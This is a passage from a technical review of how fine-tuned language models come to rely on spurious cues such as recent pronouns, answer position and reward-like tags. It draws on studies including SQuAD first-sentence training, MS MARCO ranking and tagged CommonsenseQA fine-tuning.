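Amirzadeh and colleagues don't mention repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so each model's shift appears to come from a single run. That makes it harder to judge how much chance in training affected the results.

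### Last, or merely close

Amirzadeh and colleagues describe their control for names in two ways. In the main text, they say they replace both names with "he" or "she". In the appendix, they say they delete the surname and replace only the first name. The appendix version fits the plots, which have one cue fewer than the originals.

The main patterns held without the surname. This matters most for BERT, because its move from two cues to one could have simply reflected learning to ignore surnames. BERT's highest score still rose by at least 75% in every group, and GPT-2 still favoured later cues even when the first cue was a pronoun.

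After the replacement, the texts that originally had two cues contain a single pronoun near the start, which is both the first cue and the last. In BERT, the pronoun's highest score rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to 0.83 after, while in GPT-2 it was only 0.09 before and 0.06 after. If fine-tuning had taught GPT-2 to rely on whichever cue comes last, this pronoun's score should have risen as well.

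A preference for nearby cues would explain the results better. In longer texts the last cue is also the closest to the target, while a lone pronoun at the start is usually much further away. This evidence is indirect, because biographies with only two cues may differ from the rest in other ways. A better test would keep the cues in order and insert neutral words between the last cue and the target. If the last cue's score fell as the gap widened, distance would be the more likely explanation.

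The low score also leaves open what GPT-2 used in these texts instead. Biographies contain many unlisted words that also predict gender, such as "footballer", which would be a spurious cue under the definition used here. The study averages all the unlisted words together, so it doesn't measure the effect of "footballer" separately.

Replacing the names also doesn't show why the shift happened. Amirzadeh and colleagues mention changing the names in the test, but not retraining the models on texts without names. During fine-tuning, every biography began with a name, and any pronouns came later. There are thousands of first names but only a few pronouns, which occur often, so gender may be easier for a model to learn from pronouns. GPT-2 could therefore have learned to rely on gender cues late in the text, and replacing the names afterwards wouldn't undo that.

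### The default preference for recent words

Pretrained decoders already favour recent words on ordinary text. Rahimi and colleagues slid a ten-word window over text, so that the same words appeared in every position, and measured how much of the importance fell on the last two words. An even spread would give 20%. In the early layers of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the share was about 30% to 40%. It grew with depth, in both natural and shuffled text, until the last word had almost all the importance. The growth also appeared with 50-word windows.

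Some of that growth comes from the architecture. A decoder computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so no other position can matter after the final layer. By then, attention has moved information from earlier words into that vector. The last position's score therefore rises partly because of this transfer, and the earlier words may still affect the prediction. The early layers better indicate how much the model relies on the words themselves, and they show a moderate preference for recent words.

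Rahimi and colleagues also found that, in all four models and most layers, function words (such as pronouns and prepositions) gained more importance from being near the end than content words (such as nouns and verbs) did. Content words were relatively more important near the beginning. In the biographies, the first cue is a name, which is a content word, and the later cues are often pronouns. A decoder would therefore probably rely more on the later cues before fine-tuning, as GPT-2 did.

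The preference varies between models, however. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) built prompts from random tokens in which one token, A, appeared several times and also came last. They measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier A. Because the tokens were random and the researchers averaged over about 5,000 prompts, meaning could not favour one position over another.

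Mistral-7B gave more probability to tokens that had followed a late A, while Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, favoured tokens that had followed an early A. Gemma-2-9B favoured the middle when A appeared only a few times and the end when it appeared more often. We therefore can't assume that every model that generates text prefers late cues. The results don't show which preferences came from pretraining, because the four transformers in this test were all instruction-tuned.

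### Whether fine-tuning amplified the default

The best evidence for amplification is that GPT-2 and BERT moved in opposite directions after training on the same biographies with the same kind of loss. GPT-2 already relied more on later cues and shifted further towards the last one, while BERT already relied more on early cues and shifted towards the first. If the shift had come only from something in the data, such as pronouns being easier to learn than names, both models should have moved towards the later cues.

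GPT-2's results on texts with two cues are also consistent with fine-tuning having strengthened a preference for nearby words. After fine-tuning, the score of a lone, distant pronoun fell, while the scores of the last cues in longer texts rose.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than their starting preference. Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads the words on both sides of the target, and it was pretrained on different text with a different task. Any of these differences could have affected how it learned from the biographies. Testing one encoder and one decoder can't establish Amirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of model prioritise cues differently.

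There is also no comparison with other fine-tuning. The last cue's share might also have risen if GPT-2 had been trained for as long on text without gender cues, in which case the pronoun task would have little to do with the rise. Training on biographies with the names replaced would show whether the contrast between names and pronouns mattered. A third possibility is that a model learns a positional preference directly from fine-tuning data in which the useful information keeps appearing in the same place. The biographies don't obviously fit this description, since nearly every cue in them gives the right answer.

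Amplification is the most plausible reading of the study, though it remains a hypothesis. It also concerns a harmless case, since the cues agree.

### When the last pronoun belongs to someone else

Relying on the most recent pronoun is a mistake when it refers to a different person. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short texts. One text introduces an accountant with "her" and then mentions a taxpayer with "their". The model has to fill in the pronoun in a later sentence about the accountant, where the more recent "their" is a misleading cue.

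Without the sentence about the taxpayer, all the models did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four pronouns. Adding one such sentence lowered their accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who did the task got 99.8% right. The 37 model variants had up to 70 billion parameters, and 29 of them were pretrained models without instruction tuning, so fine-tuning is not necessary for this kind of failure.

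The drop measures more than reliance on the last pronoun, because a model can also err by falling back on a stereotype about accountants. Gautam and colleagues found that encoders and decoders make fundamentally different kinds of errors. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. When the prompt contained a pronoun for a different person, that pronoun predicted the model's choice better than stereotypes, grammatical case or the order of the options did.

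Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined the internal workings of ten instruction-tuned decoders with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They considered three ways a model could choose a pronoun for a person. It could retrieve the pronoun the text gave that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow the stereotype for the person's occupation. Each method gives a different pronoun for a technician when the text calls the technician "they" and a customer mentioned later "she", and the stereotype for technicians is "he".

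They looked for each mechanism by training a method to find a set of directions in a model's hidden vectors. They then replaced the part of the vector along those directions with the same part from another text, and checked whether the prediction changed as it should if the model used that mechanism. In the six models with reported results, the directions for repeating the most recent pronoun gave the expected result in 64% to 100% of cases at the best layer. The other two mechanisms reached similar levels, and none of the three dominated in every model. A weighted mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour.

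Recency therefore still affects much larger and newer models than GPT-2, but it competes with other mechanisms. The results don't show whether fine-tuning strengthened it, because Trinley and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. Their texts also contain conflicting cues, unlike the biographies, where the cues agree.

No known study has repeated the biography experiment on larger models. Amirzadeh and colleagues used the base size of both models because they had limited computing resources, and left larger ones to future work. Comparing the base models of Rahimi and colleagues with the instruction-tuned models of Trinley and colleagues cannot substitute for a replication, because the two studies use different models, texts and measures. Llama-3.1-8B, which has base and instruction-tuned versions, would be a good model to start with. Running the biographies through both versions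 would show whether a current model's reliance on the last cue grows with instruction tuning. Fine-tuning the base version on the pronoun task would repeat the original experiment.

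## Position as a cue learned from fine-tuning data

In some fine-tuning sets, a model can do well by looking for the answer in one place. If the answer is in the first sentence of every training passage, for example, a model that searches only that sentence can get every label right. Position is then a cue with a reliability of p = 1, but it is spurious, because being in the first sentence doesn't make a phrase the answer.

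### Training on answers in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. A model for this task scores each word both as the possible start of the answer and as its possible end. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of BERT on the 28,263 training questions (of 87,599) with an answer in the first sentence and, for comparison, another copy on a random sample of the same size.

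They tested both copies on SQuAD's ordinary development questions, about a third of which have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 85.06 for the copy trained on the random sample and 37.48 for the copy trained on the first-sentence set. The second copy scored 85.81 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.12 on the rest. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 and 88.61 on the same two groups, so they are about equally difficult. A test set containing only questions with answers in the first sentence would not have revealed the problem.

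The same problem also appeared in BiDAF, an older recurrent network, and XLNet, a transformer that encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions.

| Fine-tuning data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Same, with passages cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
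| Same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

Models can also learn to rely on positions other than the first sentence. BERT scored 43.14 after training only on answers in the second sentence, and 66.69 after training only on answers in the fifth sentence or later. Ko and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the latter case to blurred sentence boundaries, since the fifth sentence starts at a different word position in each passage. In the full training set, 32% of answers are in the first sentence, and this skew did no visible harm.

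### Why BERT stopped finding later answers

The last two rows of the table are diagnostic tests. Cutting the training passages to their first sentence left the questions, answers and answer positions unchanged, but BERT's score on complete test passages recovered to 81.18. BERT can therefore find answers in positions where it never saw one during fine-tuning. The drop in its score came from training on the later sentences, which never contained the answer.

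The training loss suggests how this happens. If z_i is the score of word i as the start of the answer and y is the correct word, then

L = −log p_y, with p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every wrong word i

Each training step therefore lowers the score of every wrong word in proportion to the probability the model gives it. In the first-sentence set, every word after the first sentence is wrong in every example, so BERT can reduce the loss by lowering the scores of those words regardless of what they are. When the later sentences are removed, training has no scores to lower at those positions.

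Shuffling the sentences keeps all the text but spreads the answers over the passage. BERT's score then recovers to 81.90, so questions answered in a first sentence are not too unusual to teach it the general task. Any such effect could explain at most the remaining three points. Ko and colleagues don't recommend cutting or shuffling as a fix, because both break the links between sentences that some questions depend on.

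The study also compared three versions of BERT: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on all of SQuAD and one fine-tuned on the first-sentence set. It measured the cosine similarity between each word's input vector and its vector in a later layer, as a sign of how much information about the word survived. In the last layer, the model fine-tuned on the first-sentence set had higher similarities at the front of the passage than the model fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, and its similarities fell after the first few tokens. Its output scores also correlated much more strongly with these similarities, especially in the last few layers.

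They conclude that the skewed model relies heavily on the first few words. The test scores support this better than the similarities, which are only correlated with the output. Adding a training penalty to even out the similarities across positions raised the F1 score only from 37.48 to 39.96, so the uneven similarities may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. The version without fine-tuning has no trained layer for scoring answers, so the useful comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions, which started from the same weights.

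### Supplying the answer position during training

The most successful repair gives the model the positional pattern for free during training, so that it has no need to learn it. Ko and colleagues calculated how often the training answers fall in each sentence, which they call the answer prior, and added it to BERT's own prediction:

p̂_i = softmax( log p_i + g(X) · log b_i )

Here p_i is BERT's probability for word i, b_i is the prior, and g(X) is a positive weight that the model learns to compute from its hidden vectors X. Training minimises the loss on p̂. Prediction at test time uses p alone, without the prior.

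Their implementation uses the raw frequency for log b_i rather than its logarithm. For the first-sentence set, this value is 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for words in later sentences, where a true logarithm would be minus infinity.

With the weight fixed at 1, the repair raised BERT's score only to 42.24. With the learned weight, which averaged 7.42, the score reached 81.64 (85.15 on first-sentence answers and 79.79 on the others). To see why the weight matters so much, suppose that a passage has 30 words in its first sentence and 100 in the rest, and that BERT gives every word the same score.

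| Weight on the prior | Probability on the later sentences during training |
|---|---|
| no prior | 77% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 7.42 | 0.2% |

By the gradient formula, that probability also equals the total downward push on the later words. At 7.42, BERT still receives the later sentences as input, but they almost drop out of the loss, as they do when the passage ends after the first sentence. The two methods' similar scores (81.64 and 81.18) fit this account.

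A simpler repair did less. Giving the words randomly spaced position numbers, in the same order, raised the score to 50.49.

The answer prior did almost no harm where there was little to correct, lowering BERT's score on the full SQuAD set from 88.63 to 88.44. It worked less well on NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles. For models trained on first-sentence answers, it raised the score from 27.99 to 44.50, compared with 69.94 for training on the whole set. It also lowered XLNet's score on first-sentence questions by five points. Researchers also have to suspect a cue before they can calculate a prior for it, which is easier for positions than for most other cues.

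### Early answers in MS MARCO

A training set in which every answer is in the first sentence is artificial, but MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions that many researchers use to train ranking models, has a natural skew. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues, 2021) located the answers within its relevant passages and found them heavily concentrated towards the beginning. Answers in SQuAD 2.0 are spread much more evenly.

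The way people collected the data may explain the difference. MS MARCO annotators saw a question with ten candidate passages, which may have favoured passages that answer early. SQuAD annotators instead wrote questions for a passage they were given. An earlier study by Hofstätter and others found that annotators who saw one question and one passage at a time chose answers that were spread evenly across the passage.

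Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether ranking models learn the skew in answer position by cutting each passage at a random word and swapping the two parts. The passage remains relevant to the question, but the answer can now appear anywhere in it. They scored a BERT ranker by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged across questions.

| Training passages | Ordinary test | Rotated test |
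|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Rotated | 0.357 | 0.355 |

The model that relies on position scores higher than the other on the standard test but lower on the rotated one, so a team choosing by the standard benchmark would pick it. Rotation also damages the text slightly, but on SQuAD it lowered the score of the same kind of model only from 0.892 to 0.884, so most of the drop on MS MARCO probably comes from position.

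The problem is worse for whole documents. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) compared over 20 ranking models on MS MARCO documents and another collection, and found that models able to read long documents did little or no better than those that read only the start. On a version of MS MARCO with the relevant passage placed far into the document, the models that read only the start did about as well as random ranking. The ordinary MS MARCO benchmark therefore hardly tests whether a model uses the rest of a document.

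### Preferences that were there before fine-tuning

MS MARCO can also strengthen a preference that a model already has. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever that turns each document into a single vector for searching, and tested it at each stage of training.

One study started from T5, an encoder-decoder model, and continued its pretraining on restoring hidden pieces of text, which the model did equally well in every part of a document. The study then trained the model to give similar vectors to two random excerpts from the same document. After this stage, a document's vector resembled its early parts more than its later ones, even though the excerpts came from anywhere in the document. Finally, the study fine-tuned the model on MS MARCO, where the median relevant passage starts only 746 characters into the document.

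For 1,130 queries, Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage to ten different places in its document. Retrieval improved when the passage came first and got worse when they moved it anywhere else. More fine-tuning widened the gap. They suspect that the preference began because web writers tend to put their main points first. They didn't fine-tune on documents with evenly spread answers, so it isn't certain that the skew toward early answers widened the gap. The rotation experiment has that control, but only for short passages.

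Architecture can produce positional preferences too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a recurrent model that generates one item at a time was trained to recall lists in which every item mattered equally. It tended to start with the first item, whereas T5 was about equally likely to start anywhere. A position effect in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence of skewed fine-tuning data unless the model is compared with a base model or one trained on balanced data.

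### Instruction tuning and long prompts

Current models read prompts thousands of times longer than a SQuAD question, and most have gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether this tuning creates position effects. They gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last.

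Instruction-tuning examples commonly put the instruction at the start, so "Lost in the Middle" tested whether tuning contributes to the U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is highest when the relevant document is at the start or end of the context. The base model MPT-30B had the same U-shaped curve as its instruction-tuned version. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 after tuning. In Llama-2, the effect of tuning varied with model size. The gap fell from 20 points to 10 in the 13-billion-parameter model and barely changed in the 70-billion model. The 7-billion model was most accurate when the relevant document came late, both before and after tuning.

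Tuning therefore reduced the effect or left it unchanged in these models. The Llama-2 chat versions had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects. All the models are several generations old.

A difference of a few points between a base model and its tuned version may also depend on the prompt. In *Mixing Matters* (2026), changing only the prompt template reduced a transformer's advantage for early evidence from 0.070 to 0.005 on 200 exploratory questions. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the preference for early text fades once a prompt fills more than half of the model's context window, the longest input it can take. If fine-tuning also extends the window, the same prompt fills less of it, which may change the curve.

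Some preference for early documents may be sensible, since search engines put the best results first. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant documents and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly for those in the middle and at the end. A preference that weakens when the model is told the order is random is less worrying than BERT's, which came from the training labels alone.

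Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's tendency to miss information in the middle of a long context. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers depend on segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This was meant to teach the model that any position can matter, and the trained model missed much less of the information in the middle. Shuffling the sentences in SQuAD serves the same purpose for shorter texts.

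Newer models still show position effects. *Lost at the End* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, scored 16.5 points higher when the right passage came first among ten than when it came last. The experiment has no base model for comparison, so it can't show what tuning contributed.

### Reasoning traces and long-range recall

The content of the fine-tuning data can matter more than fine-tuning itself. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with layers that need less computation and compress the earlier text into a running summary. The few remaining attention layers do most of the long-range recall. They fine-tuned these models on either worked solutions to maths problems or ordinary instructions, then asked the models to find one planted fact in a long text.

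These are the scores of HypeNet-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the third of three versions of the task:

| | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| After worked solutions | 98.2% | 22.8% |
| After ordinary instructions | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning improved recall from the shorter text, but fine-tuning on the worked solutions reduced recall from the longer one. On another version, it reduced accuracy at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 9.4%.

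Zhou and colleagues argue that each step of a worked solution depends mainly on the step just before it. Under that assumption, they show that the upper limit on the training signal for attention between two tokens shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. The query and key weights, which determine where a model attends, would then learn mostly from nearby words. Looking nearby would fit most of the labels, much as looking in the first sentence did in SQuAD.

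Putting the query and key weights from before fine-tuning back into the attention layers of the fine-tuned HypeNet-9B raised its recall from 22.8% to 42.6%, while its score on a set of competition maths problems fell only from 39.8% to 37.6%. In a smaller model, restoring the value weights instead made recall worse. This is good evidence that much of the damage is in the query and key weights.

The proposed cause is less certain. The training signal also decays with distance during pretraining, so decay alone can't explain why worked solutions do harm and instructions don't. The researchers also found that worked solutions repeat their words over longer distances than general prose does (about 172 tokens against 115), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only nearby text matters in such solutions.

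These experiments vary the length of the text but not the position of the fact within it, so they show that the models become worse at finding facts in long texts, not that they favor facts near the end. Ordinary transformers, which have attention in every layer, may be less affected.

### When the question asks for a position

Position is sometimes the right cue for a model to use. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for items by their place in a short list, such as the second from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 got this wrong 27% of the time on a list of four letters. On lists of 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. It reported list lengths almost perfectly, so an inability to count doesn't explain the failure.

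The researchers then built PosBench, a training set of about 70,000 examples drawn from artificial lists, lines of code and lists in existing instruction data. They deliberately skewed it so that only 30% of the generated questions count forwards. After LoRA fine-tuning on PosBench, Qwen3.5-4B's overall accuracy on PyIndex, a set of short Python expressions that pick items from a list, rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. Accuracy rose from 17% to 71% on counting backwards and from 93% to 99% on counting forwards, so the skew towards backward questions did not reduce accuracy on forward ones. Here the question states which direction to use, and a model that always counted backwards would have failed on 30% of the training questions.

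The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe 20 test questions per category, but scores of 17% and 71% are impossible on 20 questions with one answer each, so it is unclear how many trials the figures rest on. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter reached only 36.2%, but that run covered a fifth of the data at a fifth of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA is better for teaching position.

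## Tokens and labels that predict the answer in training

A model can learn to rely on a spurious cue even when the training labels are correct. In Jia and Wu's arithmetic example, the reward tag agrees with the correct label, so the model can lower its loss either by relying on the tag or by doing the arithmetic.

### How strongly training pulls on each cue

A model with two cues is enough to show this. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model add up its cues x₁ and x₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, so that f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The sign of f is the prediction. Training minimises the logistic loss

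L = E[ log(1 + exp(−y f)) ]

where E is the average over the training examples. The gradient for each weight is

∂L/∂w_i = −E[ y x_i σ(−y f) ], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If both weights start at zero, then f = 0 for every example and σ(0) = ½, which leaves

∂L/∂w_i = −½ E[ y x_i ]

Training moves a weight against its gradient, so the initial pull towards using a cue is ½ E[y x_i]. If a cue is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, then E[y x_i] = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The pull is therefore (2p − 1)/2, which depends only on how often the cue agrees with the label. It is 0.5 for a perfect cue, 0.4 for one that agrees 90% of the time and zero for one that agrees half the time.

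The model also relies more on a cue that it represents with a larger value. Suppose that a tag always predicts the answer and the model represents it with size 1, while the real evidence predicts the answer 90% of the time but the model represents it only as +0.2 or −0.2.

| | Tag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size | 1 | 0.2 |
| Initial pull on the weight | 0.5 | 0.08 |
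| Contribution to f after one step of size 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The gradient on the tag's weight is about six times larger. The tag's contribution to the prediction is 31 times larger, because the tag's size scales the gradient and then multiplies the resulting weight.

The tag then slows learning from the evidence. The factor σ(−y f) shrinks as the model becomes surer of the right answer. If the evidence's weight is still near zero when the tag's weight reaches 4, the factor is 0.018 instead of 0.5, so the gradient on the evidence's weight has fallen by 96%. The evidence is also wrong in a tenth of the examples, so training never raises its contribution above log 9, or about 2.2 in log-odds, while the contribution of a tag that is never wrong has no such limit.

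If an experimenter removes the tag from the trained model's input, the model relies on the evidence and is right 90% of the time. If the experimenter instead makes the tag point to the wrong answer, the tag outweighs the evidence and the model is always wrong. Language models are far more complicated, but Jia and Wu's experiments show the same two results together.

### How easily a pretrained model yields a feature

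In a pretrained model, the nearest thing to a cue's size is how easily the model can learn to detect it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this extractability and measure it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. A classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one, and better predictions make that block cheaper to send:

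MDL = Σ_k −log₂ p_k(labels of block k), where p_k comes from a classifier trained on blocks 1 to k − 1

A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples has a low minimum description length (MDL). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this version of MDL never transmits the model itself. It therefore doesn't require an estimate of the model's complexity, which is hard to judge from a neural network's parameter count.

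Lovering and colleagues paired a target feature, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature that accompanies it in training. They then replaced some of the training data with examples that had only the spurious feature, and looked for the smallest share of these counterexamples that made the model use the target feature.

The first experiment used a small network that read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which had a minimum description length (MDL) of about 290 bits, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to stop the network from relying on the spurious feature. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, which had an MDL of about 398,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

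They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature is subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one.

The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, the models used it even if the two features always occurred together in training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias for reinforcement learning.

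These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to rely on a feature. Testing that would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model's reliance on it changes too.

Description length also suggests when more data should help. The two-part version is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose a tag rule takes 20 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the real rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the tag rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the real rule gives the shorter total only after about 3,400 examples. If the tag were always right, its rule would need no corrections and would stay shorter with any amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this principle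 to predict which features a model will use at different amounts of data, and reports accurate predictions on partly synthetic datasets.

### A preference that takes a lot of pretraining

Pretraining can make a model prefer a linguistic feature to a surface one, but this takes much more text than learning to detect the features. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion.

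"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) uses 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature fit every training label equally well. In one task, every positive sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains "the". Each test sentence has only one of the two features. The score is the correlation between the model's predictions and the grammatical feature, so it is 1 for a model that always follows the grammar and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

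When only the grammatical feature or only the surface feature fitted the labels, most models learned it almost perfectly, even after little pretraining. When both fitted, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammar with any consistency, and it still chose the surface feature much of the time. However, it usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label. Most models made little use of sentence length but relied heavily on capitalisation.

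Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences in which only the grammatical feature matched the label. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to relying on the grammatical feature between 0.1% and 0.3%, and the models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The model pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on other kinds of text, such as news, so the amount of text may not fully explain its advantage.

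*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues theoretically that learning to restore hidden words makes a model less dependent on single words that happen to predict the label, and tests this on a toy example. Such pretraining therefore offers some protection, but much less when a cue is as easy to detect as a tag next to the answer.

### Reward tags on correct answers

Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. "(Reward: 5)" marked the correct option in every training question and "(Reward: 0)" marked the others. In other training runs, they replaced "Reward" with "Score", "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp". They then moved the high value to a randomly chosen wrong option and counted how often the models chose that option.

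| Cue-follow rate by training tag | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Score | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Temperature | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Florp | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No tags in training, tested with Reward | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

When the questions had no tags, the models trained on tags still answered 72% to 78% of them correctly on average. That was 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points below the models trained without tags, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of the problem.

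The results for "Florp" show that the tag only has to agree with the label and doesn't need to mean anything. Repeating the Florp training with three random seeds gave average cue-follow rates of 98.4% to 100%.

The models trained without tags may also have relied slightly on the tag. A model that ignored the tag and missed 20% of the questions would choose the tagged option about 5% of the time, because the tag is placed at random on one of four wrong options. The measured rates were higher, at 12% to 16%, and ranged from 8.7% to 32.0% in other runs.

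Qwen3's scores for the option letters suggest that the tag outweighed the evidence for the correct answer without erasing it, which is consistent with the two-cue model. On a set of four-option questions with no tag, the correct option led the wrong option chosen for tagging by an average of 13.4 points. When the tag was added, the wrong option led by 22.9 points.

The models relied just as heavily on a tag that carries no information. When Jia and Wu put the high value on a random option, which could be the correct one, the models chose that option 99% to 100% of the time and their accuracy fell to 22–26%. When every option carried the high value, Qwen3 was right 80.0% of the time and Llama 74.3%, but Gemma only 37.3%. These figures come from one training run per model.

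### What the comparison leaves out

The 97–100% and 12–16% figures compare two kinds of fine-tuning. These figures don't measure how much either kind changed a model's reliance on the tag, which would require a usable score from before training. The original Qwen3 and Llama gave no usable option scores because option A nearly always scored highest, and Jia and Wu had no access to the original Gemma model. They also don't report how often the original models follow the tag in their written answers to these questions.

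This gap matters because the version of Qwen3 fine-tuned only on general instructions, without any tagged questions, still followed the misleading tag in about 60% of its written answers. The original models may therefore have already followed such tags fairly often. If so, ordinary training on CommonsenseQA taught them to stop, and training with tags did not. Jia and Wu raise this possibility. The fine-tuning data determined how much the fine-tuned models relied on the tag, but it is unclear how much of that reliance was new.

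### How reliable a tag has to be

Jia and Wu varied the tag's reliability on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The tag marked the correct option with probability p and a random wrong option otherwise, while the label stayed correct. The cue-follow rate rose steeply at high p. The fitted curves reached their halfway point at values of p between about 0.86 and 0.94, and most of the rise took place within an interval 0.14 to 0.27 wide.

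A simple calculation suggests why the rise comes there. Suppose a model's own reasoning gives the correct answer with probability a, and the tag marks a different option. If the two sources err independently and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the tagged option is more likely to be correct than the model's own answer whenever p is greater than a. At p = 0.5, the models answered 81% to 87% of the problems correctly without the tag, which is close to the halfway points. Jia and Wu don't test this explanation. If it is right, models should start following less reliable tags on tasks they find harder.

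The calculation would also explain why Warstadt and colleagues could change a model's preference with so few counterexamples. Their grammatical features were always right, so even a few exceptions made the surface feature less reliable than the grammatical one. In the maths problems, a tag that was wrong 5% of the time was still more reliable than the models' own answers.

On GSM8K, the tag also damaged the models' ability to answer without it. These are the accuracies with the tag removed, averaged over three training runs:

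| Tag reliability in training | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66.8% | 80.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.95 | 62.6% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.98 | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.0% |

With a perfect tag, accuracy was only 32% to 41%. Accuracy did not fall nearly as low on CommonsenseQA or on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. There, training Qwen3 with a perfect tag instead of one with p = 0.5 raised its cue-follow rate from 5.3% to 94.6% but lowered its accuracy without the tag only from 91.0% to 86.0%.

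One explanation is that the models could already answer the everyday and science questions, but needed training to pick the answer to a maths problem without writing out the steps. A tag that always predicted the answer would have removed most of the training signal for learning this, just as it reduced the signal for using the evidence in the two-cue model. The original models scored only 9% to 16% on the maths problems, which fits this explanation, though many of their answers were unreadable. Jia and Wu offer no causal explanation, because the maths runs also used a different prompt template, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

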